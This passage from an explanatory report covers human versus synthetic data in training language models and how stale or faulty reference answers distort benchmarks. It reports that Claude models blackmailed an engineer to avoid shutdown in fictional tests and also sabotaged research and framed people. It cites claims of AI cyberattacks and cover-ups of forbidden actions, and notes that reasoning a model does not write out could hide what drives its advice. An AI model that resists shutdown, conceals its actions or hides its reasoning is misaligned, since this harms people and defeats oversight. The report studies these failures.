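But people found the reasoning hard to read. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution, probably because the pretraining text was mostly in those two languages and the reward didn't favour sticking to one. This supports the second premise even when the reward is nearly always right. The rules checked whether an answer was correct but didn't measure readability, so training did nothing to preserve it.

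For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers started again from the pretrained model and first fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples. They made these "cold start" examples in several steps:

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems.
2. The researchers kept solutions with a correct final answer and a readable format.
3. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
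4. A language model used those rewrites as a guide to restyle the rest, and translated any reasoning that wasn't in the language of the question.
5. People checked the results.

The description of this process gives no figure for how many solutions people rewrote by hand, but they were editing reasoning that R1-Zero had already produced. In this report's terms, people contributed corrections and checks, and few if any of the examples were demonstrations.

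The scores below show what the examples did. AIME and CNMO are mathematics competitions, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and in ArenaHard an LLM judge compares chat replies:

| Test | R1-Zero | Pretrained model after cold-start examples | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
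| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

The model with the cold-start examples followed instructions far better than R1-Zero and wrote replies that the judge rated higher. It was worse at mathematics, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Still, training on a few thousand edited solutions raised the same pretrained model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. Another model could therefore learn from examples much of the reasoning that R1-Zero had to discover by trial and error.

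The table gives only weak support to the idea that human reasoning patterns limit a model. R1-Zero beat the finished R1 on CNMO and GPQA, but it lost narrowly on AIME, and the two models' training differed in many other ways. R1 also didn't learn from human reasoning, since its examples came from R1-Zero. A direct test would compare R1-Zero with the same model trained first on people's own solutions.

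Examples alone also didn't keep the reasoning readable. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same cold-start data, it gradually began to mix languages again. They prevented this with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language:

$$r_{\mathrm{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

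With this reward, the model kept to one language throughout training, though its programming results were slightly worse. The examples gave the model a readable style, but preserving that style during further optimisation required a score for readability.

### People don't always do what they want

Mistakes are the most obvious case in which people's behavior doesn't show what they want. The online worker in Ye and colleagues' study who described a random forest as woodland didn't want models to give that explanation. A large set of demonstrations would still show what people generally want if such errors were rare and unrelated, but many have a common cause. Contractors who earn a fixed fee per reply have a reason to write short ones, and a model trained on thousands of these would learn that people prefer brief answers. Contractors may also think an assistant should ask for missing details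 before it gives advice, but never write such questions because the task calls for a complete answer.

The same gap between what people do and what they aim to do exists in ordinary life. Someone who wants to save money may spend it the day they get it. An assistant that learned from that person's purchases would help them spend, but if it asked about their goals, it might help them save.

Some human behaviour is also unsuitable for a machine. Anthropic's *persona selection model* argues that human-like behaviour seems to be a default for AI assistants, and isn't mainly something developers have to add. Its example is Anthropic's assistant Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". A person could reasonably make that promise, but Claude couldn't keep it, so the reply was human-like without being useful.

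Human writing also includes behavior that its writers never meant anyone to copy. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this to gaps in the safety training, which consisted mostly of chats and didn't cover situations where the model acts on its own with software tools. They think the model then treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does. The models misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, staying close to human text contributed to the blackmail, because that text included stories about dangerous machines.

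Even a style that people like may not be good for them. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek's cold-start examples used "I" instead, because users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like someone's thoughts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### When the reference is another model

The penalty keeps a model close to its reference policy, so it can only keep the model close to people if the reference policy is close to them. InstructGPT's reference policy had learned from contractors' answers, but most SFT data is now synthetic. Of the roughly 800,000 examples in DeepSeek-R1's main fine-tuning set, about 600,000 were reasoning examples written by an earlier version of the model and filtered for correctness. The other 200,000 or so included writing, translation and factual questions, and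 some came from DeepSeek-V3's training data. People checked the accuracy of some of the output.

To train the reward model for helpfulness, Guo and colleagues also used a model in place of people, having DeepSeek-V3 compare 66,000 pairs of replies. They call this stage alignment with human preferences, though the preferences it used directly were DeepSeek-V3's. For subjects without a reliable reward, they used human annotation to create training data and kept reinforcement learning short.

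Synthetic data is difficult to avoid. The pretrained model behind R1-Zero had learned only from web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek didn't deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Even R1-Zero may therefore have learned indirectly from another company's assistant, although DeepSeek gave it no demonstrations.

DeepSeek also moved the anchor during training. It used a small penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.001, and replaced the reference every 400 steps with the latest version of the model being trained. Guo and colleagues did this because a model that trains for thousands of steps can end up far from where it started, and they wanted to leave it room to explore while keeping training stable. But each replacement makes all the earlier drift free. If training reached its optimum before every replacement, the model after $k$ periods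 would be

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original reference. This is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. With $\beta$ at 1, the novelist's assistant would flatter her 7% of the time after the first period, 36% after the second and 80% after the third, although it never moved far from its current reference. The same can happen more slowly when a company trains each year's reference on the previous year's answers.

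A reference model trained on another model's answers isn't necessarily worse than one trained on people's answers. If a company has carefully checked that its current assistant gives honest advice, staying close to that assistant may protect the novelist better than staying close to answers written by hurried contractors. But the protection then comes from the check, which the company has to repeat for each new reference model.

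### Teaching reasons as well as conduct

Even a perfect set of demonstrations can leave the reasons behind the replies unclear. When a contractor tells a novelist that her chapter starts slowly, the reply fits both the rule "tell the writer what you really think" and the rule "always find one fault". If every chapter in the training data had a fault, all the demonstrations could fit both rules, and the model may invent a fault when someone sends it a good chapter.

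Anthropic tried to teach the reasons too. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of the tests on average. The tests gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers then compared several sets of training examples:

| Training examples | Approximate amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
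| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in situations like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasons, in situations like the tests | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of examples, but more of them | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The assistant behaved well in every example in the first set, yet training on that set removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. Training worked much better when the examples also discussed why the assistant refused. The researchers told the model writing these examples to think about ethics, honesty and established rules, then deleted those instructions before training.

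The advice examples looked very different from the tests. In each example, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helped the user think it through but faced no dilemma itself and took no action. Training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Good conduct that a model learns in one setting can evidently carry over to another if the examples explain it.

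Much of the examples' effect came from Anthropic's constitution, a written statement of how Claude should act and why. In the last step of making the advice examples, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without this step, misbehaviour fell only to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on a large set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from question-and-answer versions of the same text. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, and learn from chats mainly how to use those facts.

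Because models wrote the examples, documents and stories, these results don't compare human demonstrations with principles. They do show that a model can learn poorly from examples that only show conduct, even when every example is correct. People's answers would have the same problem if they left out the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues got the best results by combining principles with examples. People who write demonstrations could do something similar by adding a sentence on why they wrote the reply that way.

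It's less clear whether principles keep a model close to what people want when the reward favours something else. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. This protection is most needed when the reward is faulty, as it is when the novelist's assistant learns to flatter.

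Later experience at Anthropic also suggests caution. The company's interpretability team warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

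Reasons are also harder to check than behavior. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the reasons were explanations that the assistant wrote for its readers, and the researchers switched off the model's separate private reasoning. Lindsey notes that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore learn to give the novelist excellent reasons for its advice while something else determines the advice.

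## How outdated reference answers distort benchmarks

Many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, score outputs against answers that people wrote in advance. Those answers stay the same while models improve. A stale reference is an answer that was adequate when written but is now worse than the outputs it helps to score. How it distorts scores depends on whether the benchmark counts the words an output shares with the reference, checks a final result against it, or asks a judge which of the two is better.

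### Counting shared words

Two of the most widely used automatic scores measure overlap with a reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks at sequences of one to four words:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $b$ lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L, which is common for summaries, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

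$$\mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}L} = \frac{2L}{m + n}$$

This equals 1 only when the output is identical to the reference, so a better summary can't get full marks.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, reprint several summaries of a Daily Mail article about a £140,000 handbag. The stored reference consists of the website's bullet points. It leaves out the price and doesn't name the maker, Hermes, until its last word. Applying the formula to the other summaries, with punctuation ignored, gives these scores:

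| Summary by | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19 | 0.36 | Wrongly calls the bag the world's most expensive and ends with an irrelevant question |
| Freelance writer | 11 | 0.25 | Coherent and relevant |
| Instruct Davinci | 3 | 0.08 | Accurate and coherent |

Instruct Davinci is a version of InstructGPT. Plain GPT-3 wrote the worst of the three summaries but got the highest score because it used the same phrases as the bullet points, including a typo ("brought in store").

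### Replacing the news summaries

The handbag reference was not unusually bad. Zhang and colleagues had crowd workers rate summaries of 100 articles from CNN/DM, the collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories described earlier, and 100 from XSUM, a similar collection from the BBC. Three people rated each summary. They judged whether it was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5:

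| Summaries | CNN/DM: faithful | Coherence | Relevance | XSUM: faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus, which learned from such references | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five references as examples | 98% | 4.13 | 4.49 | 77% | 4.83 | 4.33 |

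XSUM takes the bold opening of each BBC article as the summary and removes it from the text. The opening often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, which probably explains why only 37% of these references were faithful. Adding five of them to Instruct Davinci's prompt as demonstrations also reduced the share of its summaries that were faithful from 97% to 77%.

The researchers then paid six writers from Upwork to produce better references. The writers had experience with blog posts or product descriptions and were chosen through a trial round of five articles. Three writers summarised each of 100 articles in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. They earned $4 per article, which took them roughly 12 to 15 minutes. Crowd workers judged 93% of a sample of these summaries faithful and rated them 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, all higher than the scores for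 the old references.

Six annotators then compared the writers' summaries with Instruct Davinci's without knowing which was which. Instruct Davinci tended to exceed word limits, so the researchers asked it for 25 words to get about 50. Overall, the annotators liked the two sources equally. Each annotator had consistent preferences, but they hardly agreed with one another. One annotator had also written summaries for the study and, like the other writers, had used their own words. This annotator still preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though the model copied much longer passages from the articles.

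Bad references misled researchers about people as well as models. Anyone who compared Instruct Davinci with the old references would have concluded that it wrote far better than people do, when it had only tied with writers who spent 15 minutes on the task.

Better references also made the automatic scores more reliable. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. On CNN/DM, where the references were fairly relevant, the tau between ROUGE-L and people's relevance ratings was 0.72, so the two agreed on about 86% of pairs. On XSUM, the tau between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27, so a developer who used ROUGE-L to pick the more faithful of two systems would have been wrong more often than right. When the researchers recalculated ROUGE-L with the freelance writers' summaries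 as references, the relationship became clearly positive.

That check covered only 50 XSUM articles, and ROUGE-L can mislead even when the references are good. Two equally good summaries can share few words, and ROUGE-L then gives a higher score to whichever system writes more like the person who supplied the reference. Here, the writers rephrased, while Instruct Davinci copied stretches of 12 words on average.

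### Translations that follow the original too closely

Professional translators often keep close to the word order of the original and choose the most obvious equivalents, so reference translations can be correct but a little stiff. A system that translates in the same way gets a high BLEU score. Researchers at Google asked linguists to paraphrase the references as much as possible, and found that BLEU then agreed better with human judgement.

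Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this would lead developers to build better systems. They followed the recipe of the best English-to-German system from the 2019 WMT contest and built two versions. For one, they made every design choice by BLEU on the standard references, and for the other by BLEU on paraphrased ones. Linguists then rated translations of 1,000 new sentences:

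| Measure | Built with standard references | Built with paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Quality, from 0 to 6 | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Share of comparisons won on fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

Developers would normally treat a five-point difference in BLEU as decisive, so they would have discarded the better system. The scores on paraphrased references are low because a heavy paraphrase shares few word sequences with any natural translation. They also differ little between systems, so rounding error or a different set of sentences could matter more than with ordinary BLEU.

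Standard references may reward average wording. One design choice, combining the predictions of four models, raised BLEU by up to 1.9 points on the standard references but lowered it by 0.3 on the paraphrased ones. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the combination favours average wording on which all four models agree. This is similar to the majority vote among chess players described earlier, but in prose the most common choice can be the dullest.

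The remedy in this case was more human writing. Linguists had to paraphrase 1,500 sentences for the development set alone, and their versions were useful because they differed from the usual ones.

### Wrong answers in the key

Wording matters much less when a question has one correct result, such as a number. The risk then lies in the answer key.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on 5 of them. Model A answers all 100 correctly and scores 95, because it disagrees with the key on those 5. Model B answers 96 correctly but scores 99, because its four mistakes match errors in the key. Any score above 95 on this test means the model repeated at least one of the key's errors. The model may have seen the key during training, or it may share a misconception with the person who wrote it.

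The same five errors barely matter when models are weak. Let $a$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly and $e$ the share of wrong keys. If the model does equally well on questions with sound and faulty keys, and never repeats the key's mistakes, then the share of its rejected answers that are in fact correct is

$$\frac{e\,a}{1 - a(1 - e)}$$

If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, then for a model that gets half the questions right, about 5% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. For a model that gets 98% right, that share is about 71%. An answer key can therefore become too poor to use as models improve, even if the key stays the same.

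Researchers have been checking the answer keys of well-known benchmarks for several years. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions MMLU-Redux, a re-annotation of the general-knowledge test MMLU, and the Platinum project, whose corrected tests include GSM8K-Platinum, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It also cites a 2025 audit of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions. The research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. If so, a model with perfect knowledge of both subjects would score only about 70% on those questions. Correcting a test once may not be enough, since later audits of programming benchmarks found further defects after experts had curated them.

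### A 2026 audit of physics tests

Ansari and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale University, suspected that low scores on physics tests said more about the tests than about the models. Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. When a benchmark had marked an answer wrong, they decided whether the fault lay in the question or its key, in the grading, or in the model's answer. The last two columns give the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol:

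| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model's error | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics questions | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not available | 2 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 21 | not available | 5 | 32.3 | 87.5 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0 | 92.1 |
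| All six | 194 | 95 | 19 | – | – |

The model was at fault in only 19 of 308 cases. Many of the others did not involve a wrong reference answer. In one PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, the grading program gave no credit for the model's answer, $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, even though it equals the key's answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$. A CritPt question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, although they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

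The jump in scores is less certain than the count of faults. For four of the benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on every attempt, then dropped the faulty ones. This cut the HLE physics questions from 202 to 116. Removing 86 questions that a model always misses would lift a score of 47.3% to about 82% without any change in its answers. The corrected score is fair only if the model would have done about as well on sound versions of the dropped questions as on the rest. This is plausible, because the researchers say the model had often solved the dropped questions correctly although the answer key was wrong.

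CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of materials, gives cleaner evidence because experts dropped only one of its 50 questions and kept the same grading method. After they repaired 29 of the questions, the score rose by 26 points.

Basing corrections on one model's failures can also change the ranking. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked below Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro before the corrections and slightly above both after them. Most of the corrections were to the grading and helped all three models, but the dropped questions were ones that GPT-5.6 Sol in particular had missed.

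In the 100-question example, Model B has only one rejected answer, so a review of only its failures would find one wrong key and drop that question. B would then score 99 out of 99, and A, which knows all the answers, would score 95 out of 99. Reviewing every answer marked wrong for either model would find all five wrong keys.

### When the specialists' solutions were wrong

Even careful experts can write answer keys that contain errors. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for unpublished calculations from their own areas. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors adapted a problem from one of their recent papers, for example by moving a calculation from five dimensions to four. The researchers converted every answer to numbers that a model couldn't guess, so grading didn't depend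 on notation.

GPT-6 Astra, using web search and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues first gave it a lower score because they thought it had failed several problems besides the one it missed. When they looked more closely and consulted the contributors, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each time a contributor corrected a solution, Astra's answer was right.

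The one problem it missed asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution involves a play on the terms in the prompt. None of the five models tested solved it.

The formula for rejected answers predicts this pattern. Once a model is right 98% of the time, most of its disagreements with a slightly faulty answer key will come from errors in the key, even if leading specialists wrote it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 27 of the problems, and at that level a disagreement would usually have been the model's mistake.

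A few errors may remain. The researchers rechecked a problem when Astra disagreed with the key, so they could have missed a mistake that Astra and the contributor both made. Two independent calculations would rarely produce the same wrong number, but some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, so those calculations weren't fully independent. After the final runs, an automated check found two questions that didn't specify a convention, and the key now accepts each convention the models chose.

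### When the best models nearly always win

Even an error-free reference answer can stop being useful. In some benchmarks, a judge compares each model's work with the same fixed answer, written by an expert (as in GDPval) or an older model (GPT-4 in AlpacaEval). The comparison is most informative when the model wins about half the time. Once the best models nearly always win, their scores bunch together just below 100%.

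On GDPval's 220 public tasks, a model that beats the experts 97% of the time and one that beats them 99% of the time differ by only about four tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Telling the two models apart with reasonable confidence would take nearly 400 tasks.

Comparing the two models directly is far more efficient. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, assumes that

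$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. This is the logistic formula used for reward models, on a different scale. A model that wins 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1 against the experts, and one that wins 97% has odds of about 32 to 1. If the formula holds, the first model should beat the second about 75% of the time, or on 166 of the 220 tasks. A gap of four tasks becomes one that nobody could mistake for luck.

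### How GDPval-AA rates models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes this approach in GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version:

1. Each model attempts the 220 tasks as an agent that can run programs and search the web, with up to 250 turns per task.
2. The system picks two models' submissions for the same task and randomly labels them A and B.
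3. One of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) reads the task, its files and both submissions, and decides which is better.
4. After a first round that spreads comparisons evenly, the system mostly pairs models with similar ratings, since those results are the hardest to predict and therefore the most informative.
5. A statistical model finds the ratings that best fit all the verdicts.

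The last step uses Crowd-BT, a method that allows for unreliable judges. In its usual form, the probability that judge $k$ prefers A is

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\, \sigma(s_A - s_B) + (1 - \eta_k)\, \sigma(s_B - s_A)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two submissions' models and $\eta_k$ is the judge's reliability. A judge with $\eta_k = 1$ follows the strengths as well as the formula allows. One with $\eta_k = 0.5$ is tossing a coin, and its verdicts don't affect the ratings.

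Verdicts fix only the differences between ratings, so somebody has to choose where the scale starts. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000. By the Elo formula, its ratings at the time imply these results:

| Model | Rating | Expected wins against people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 as a fallback) | 1818 | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1638 | 97.5% |
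| GPT-5.5 | 1531 | 95.5% |

Against people, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are less than two points apart, but Fable 5 should win 74% of direct comparisons between them.

Human performance is hard to use as an anchor for Elo ratings when people rarely win. If experts won 2 of 220 comparisons with a model, they would rate about 815 points below it. If they won only 1, the gap would be 936, so a single verdict would move the human level by more than the distance between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Comparing experts with weaker models, which they beat more often, gives a steadier estimate, but the result then depends on the Elo formula holding across the whole range.

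In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the anchor to make ratings more stable as it added models. The current version fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* leaderboard in late November with 1866, give or take 26 points. The next five entries' margins overlapped with the leader's, so even direct comparisons no longer separated the top few. Its 9-point lead over second place implies that it would beat that model about 51% of the time. Artificial Analysis has dropped GDPval-AA from the tests behind its main index, though it still publishes the ratings.

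### Automatic judges and their shared preferences

Automatic judges make it affordable to compare dozens of models, but they have biases of their own. The first version of GDPval-AA used only Gemini 3 Pro as a judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. A panel of models from three companies is an improvement, because a judge's bias toward its own company's style has less effect on the ratings. But if all three judges rate neat layouts or chatbot prose higher than people do, rotating among them doesn't correct that bias.

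Crowd-BT doesn't help with this either, because it treats a preference that all the judges share as real quality. It corrects for judges who make random mistakes, which pull all the ratings closer together without changing their order.

A judge's overall agreement with people doesn't show how large this bias is. OpenAI's own automatic grader for GDPval agreed with experts about 66% of the time, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, an online encyclopedia entry on systems-analysis.ru. That is close to the 71% agreement between experts, but the grader's rate would be the same whether its mistakes were random or consistently favoured polished documents.

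The judges may have rated models too generously. GPT-5.5's June rating implies that it beats people 95.5% of the time, but in OpenAI's test with human graders, it won or tied only 84.9% of the time. The model had different tools and settings in the two tests, which may explain some of the gap.

Reference-free metrics have the same weakness, and it is worse because developers can train on them directly. That is probably why the translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT did so much better in the automatic rankings of the 2025 WMT contest than in the human ones. A bad reference can't distort these metrics, but nothing outside the model can correct the score when the model misinterprets a text.

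### Rubrics and harder questions

Rubrics avoid the overlap problem, since a summary of the handbag article can give the price and the maker in any words. But a rubric's criteria can still be wrong, just as an answer key can.

Strict scoring makes errors in a rubric distort results more. On a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, the median task has 55 criteria, and a document passes only if it meets all of them. If 1% of the criteria were wrong in a way that no correct document could satisfy, about 42% of tasks with 55 criteria would be impossible to pass.

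A rubric also covers only what its writer thought of. In Harvey's studies, experts who compared two thorough documents often chose based on whether one contained made-up facts. The benchmark now checks for these separately, and a document with a serious fabrication scores zero on the task, no matter how many criteria it meets.

Another response to high scores is to keep only the hardest questions. Artificial Analysis uses 40 of CritPt's 70 physics problems in its index, after removing the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. This restores the differences between models but concentrates any remaining errors. Suppose strong models always solve 90 of the 95 sound questions in the earlier example. Removing those 90 leaves ten questions, five of which have wrong reference answers. A hard subset therefore needs more careful checking than the full test, and CritPt's subset comes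 from a revised version of the benchmark.

### Secret keys and the cost of checking

Expert review corrects the answer key, but it is slow, and fewer people can review harder tests. Ansari and colleagues checked only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems because they couldn't find enough people with the right specialities.

Keeping an answer key private prevents models from memorising it, and in September Artificial Analysis doubled the share of its index that depends on private material to 40%. But secrecy also makes review even harder, because outsiders can't see the key to correct it. CritPt's solutions are private, so Ansari and colleagues had to work out their own. Graded against these, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems they checked, before they had repaired any questions. Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on all 70. The researchers attributed most of the gap to differences in evaluation,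 but they couldn't compare the two sets of solutions to find out exactly where the scores diverged.

A few outside specialists could still check a private answer key if its owner showed them the questions on which strong models agree with one another but not with the key. This would take them much less time than solving every question again, though it would miss errors that the models share with the key.

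Once a benchmark rates models only against one another, no amount of checking can restore the comparison with people. Adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change the predictions of which model would win, so Claude Opus 5.5's rating of 1866, on a scale fixed to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, doesn't show whether it works better than an accountant or a nurse. That rating also isn't comparable with Fable 5's 1818 from June. The old human level can't safely be carried over to the new scale, because a model may beat other models through better formatting and still lose to a professional who understood what the client needed. Comparing models with professionals again would require paying professionals to do a new set of tasks and paying others to judge the results.

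## What AI companies now ask people to produce

AI companies pay professionals to carry out tasks and judge results, but much of this work is used to train new models rather than to compare them with people. The tasks have changed since InstructGPT, whose contractors wrote short answers and ranked outputs. Today, a professional might spend a day writing grading criteria, making up a mining company's files, or looking for questions that a model gets wrong.

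### How Meta moved from answers to comparisons

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of the change at Meta. The researchers began with public collections containing millions of instructions and answers, but many were too poor or too similar to teach a chat assistant. They set the collections aside and paid vendors for new examples, in which an annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. One annotator asked for a poem to help memorise the first ten chemical elements, then wrote a line about each. The model improved notably with far fewer examples, although the results varied markedly between vendors.

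To check the quality of this data, Meta's researchers compared the annotators' answers with the fine-tuned model's on 180 examples. They were surprised to find that the model's answers were often just as good. This led them to stop collecting written answers at 27,540 and put more of the annotators' time into preference data. They don't report a win rate, so this is weaker evidence than the blind comparisons described earlier.

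Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, or roughly 51 for every written answer. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read replies from two versions of the model, chose the better one and marked how much better it was.

Comparisons go out of date too. Meta collected new ones every week, because a reward model becomes less accurate once the assistant writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Comparisons are also less informative when the two replies are closer in quality. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choice on 81% of the pairs in which they thought one reply was significantly better, but on only 55% of those in which they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

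In the later rounds, the model's own answers served as the examples to copy:

1. The latest model wrote $K$ answers to each prompt.
2. The best available reward model scored them.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the answer with the highest score, $y^* = \arg\max_{i \le K} r(x, y_i)$.

Touvron and colleagues call the highest-scoring of a model's sampled answers the new gold standard. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 10 answers would score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. A contractor's answer would have to be better than the model's best sampled answer, not just its typical one, to be worth training the model to imitate.

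The method had a side effect resembling model collapse. The third version, trained only on the second version's answers, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions largely fixed the problem, though the researchers published no figures for this. Keeping old material had also helped in the experiments on accumulating data.

### Where people remain in the recipe

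Meta's Llama 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4, both from 2024, also relied mainly on model-written answers, which people compared, rated or edited.

The growing size of training datasets made the change hard to avoid. Lambert puts Stanford's Alpaca, an early synthetic dataset from 2023, at about 10 million training tokens. Tülu 3 has about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset of worked reasoning, has on the order of 10 billion. A person writing 1,000 tokens an hour would need ten million hours to write that much. At $50 an hour, that would cost $500 million, so nobody would commission it at this scale even if people wrote better reasoning than models do.

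Lambert divides the work between people and models by the kind of data:

- For the answers used in SFT, synthetic data has largely won. Stronger models write better answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.
- For preferences, the evidence is mixed. In academic studies, models' judgements train assistants about as well as people's, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.
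- For evaluation, models can do the scoring, but people still have to create the benchmarks and establish the correct answers.

The split over preferences may come down to two kinds of error. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's summary of Lambert's chapter, gives a rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preferences have low noise and high bias. Suppose a judge's scores are off by $b$ on average and scatter around that average with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $n$ independent judgements go into an average, its expected squared error is

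$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If human judges have bias $b = 0$ and noise $\sigma = 1$, and the model has $b = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, a single judgement from the model is far more accurate, with an error of 0.13 against 1 for a person. Averaging more judgements reduces noise but not bias, so people become more accurate once there are 23 judgements from each. With 100 each, the error is 0.01 for people and 0.04 for the model.

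This favours human judgement only if people's errors cancel out. If most people like flattery, as the novelist's judges did, they are biased too. The usual compromise is to let models judge routine cases and send difficult or sensitive ones to people.

### A prompt, an ideal answer and a list of criteria

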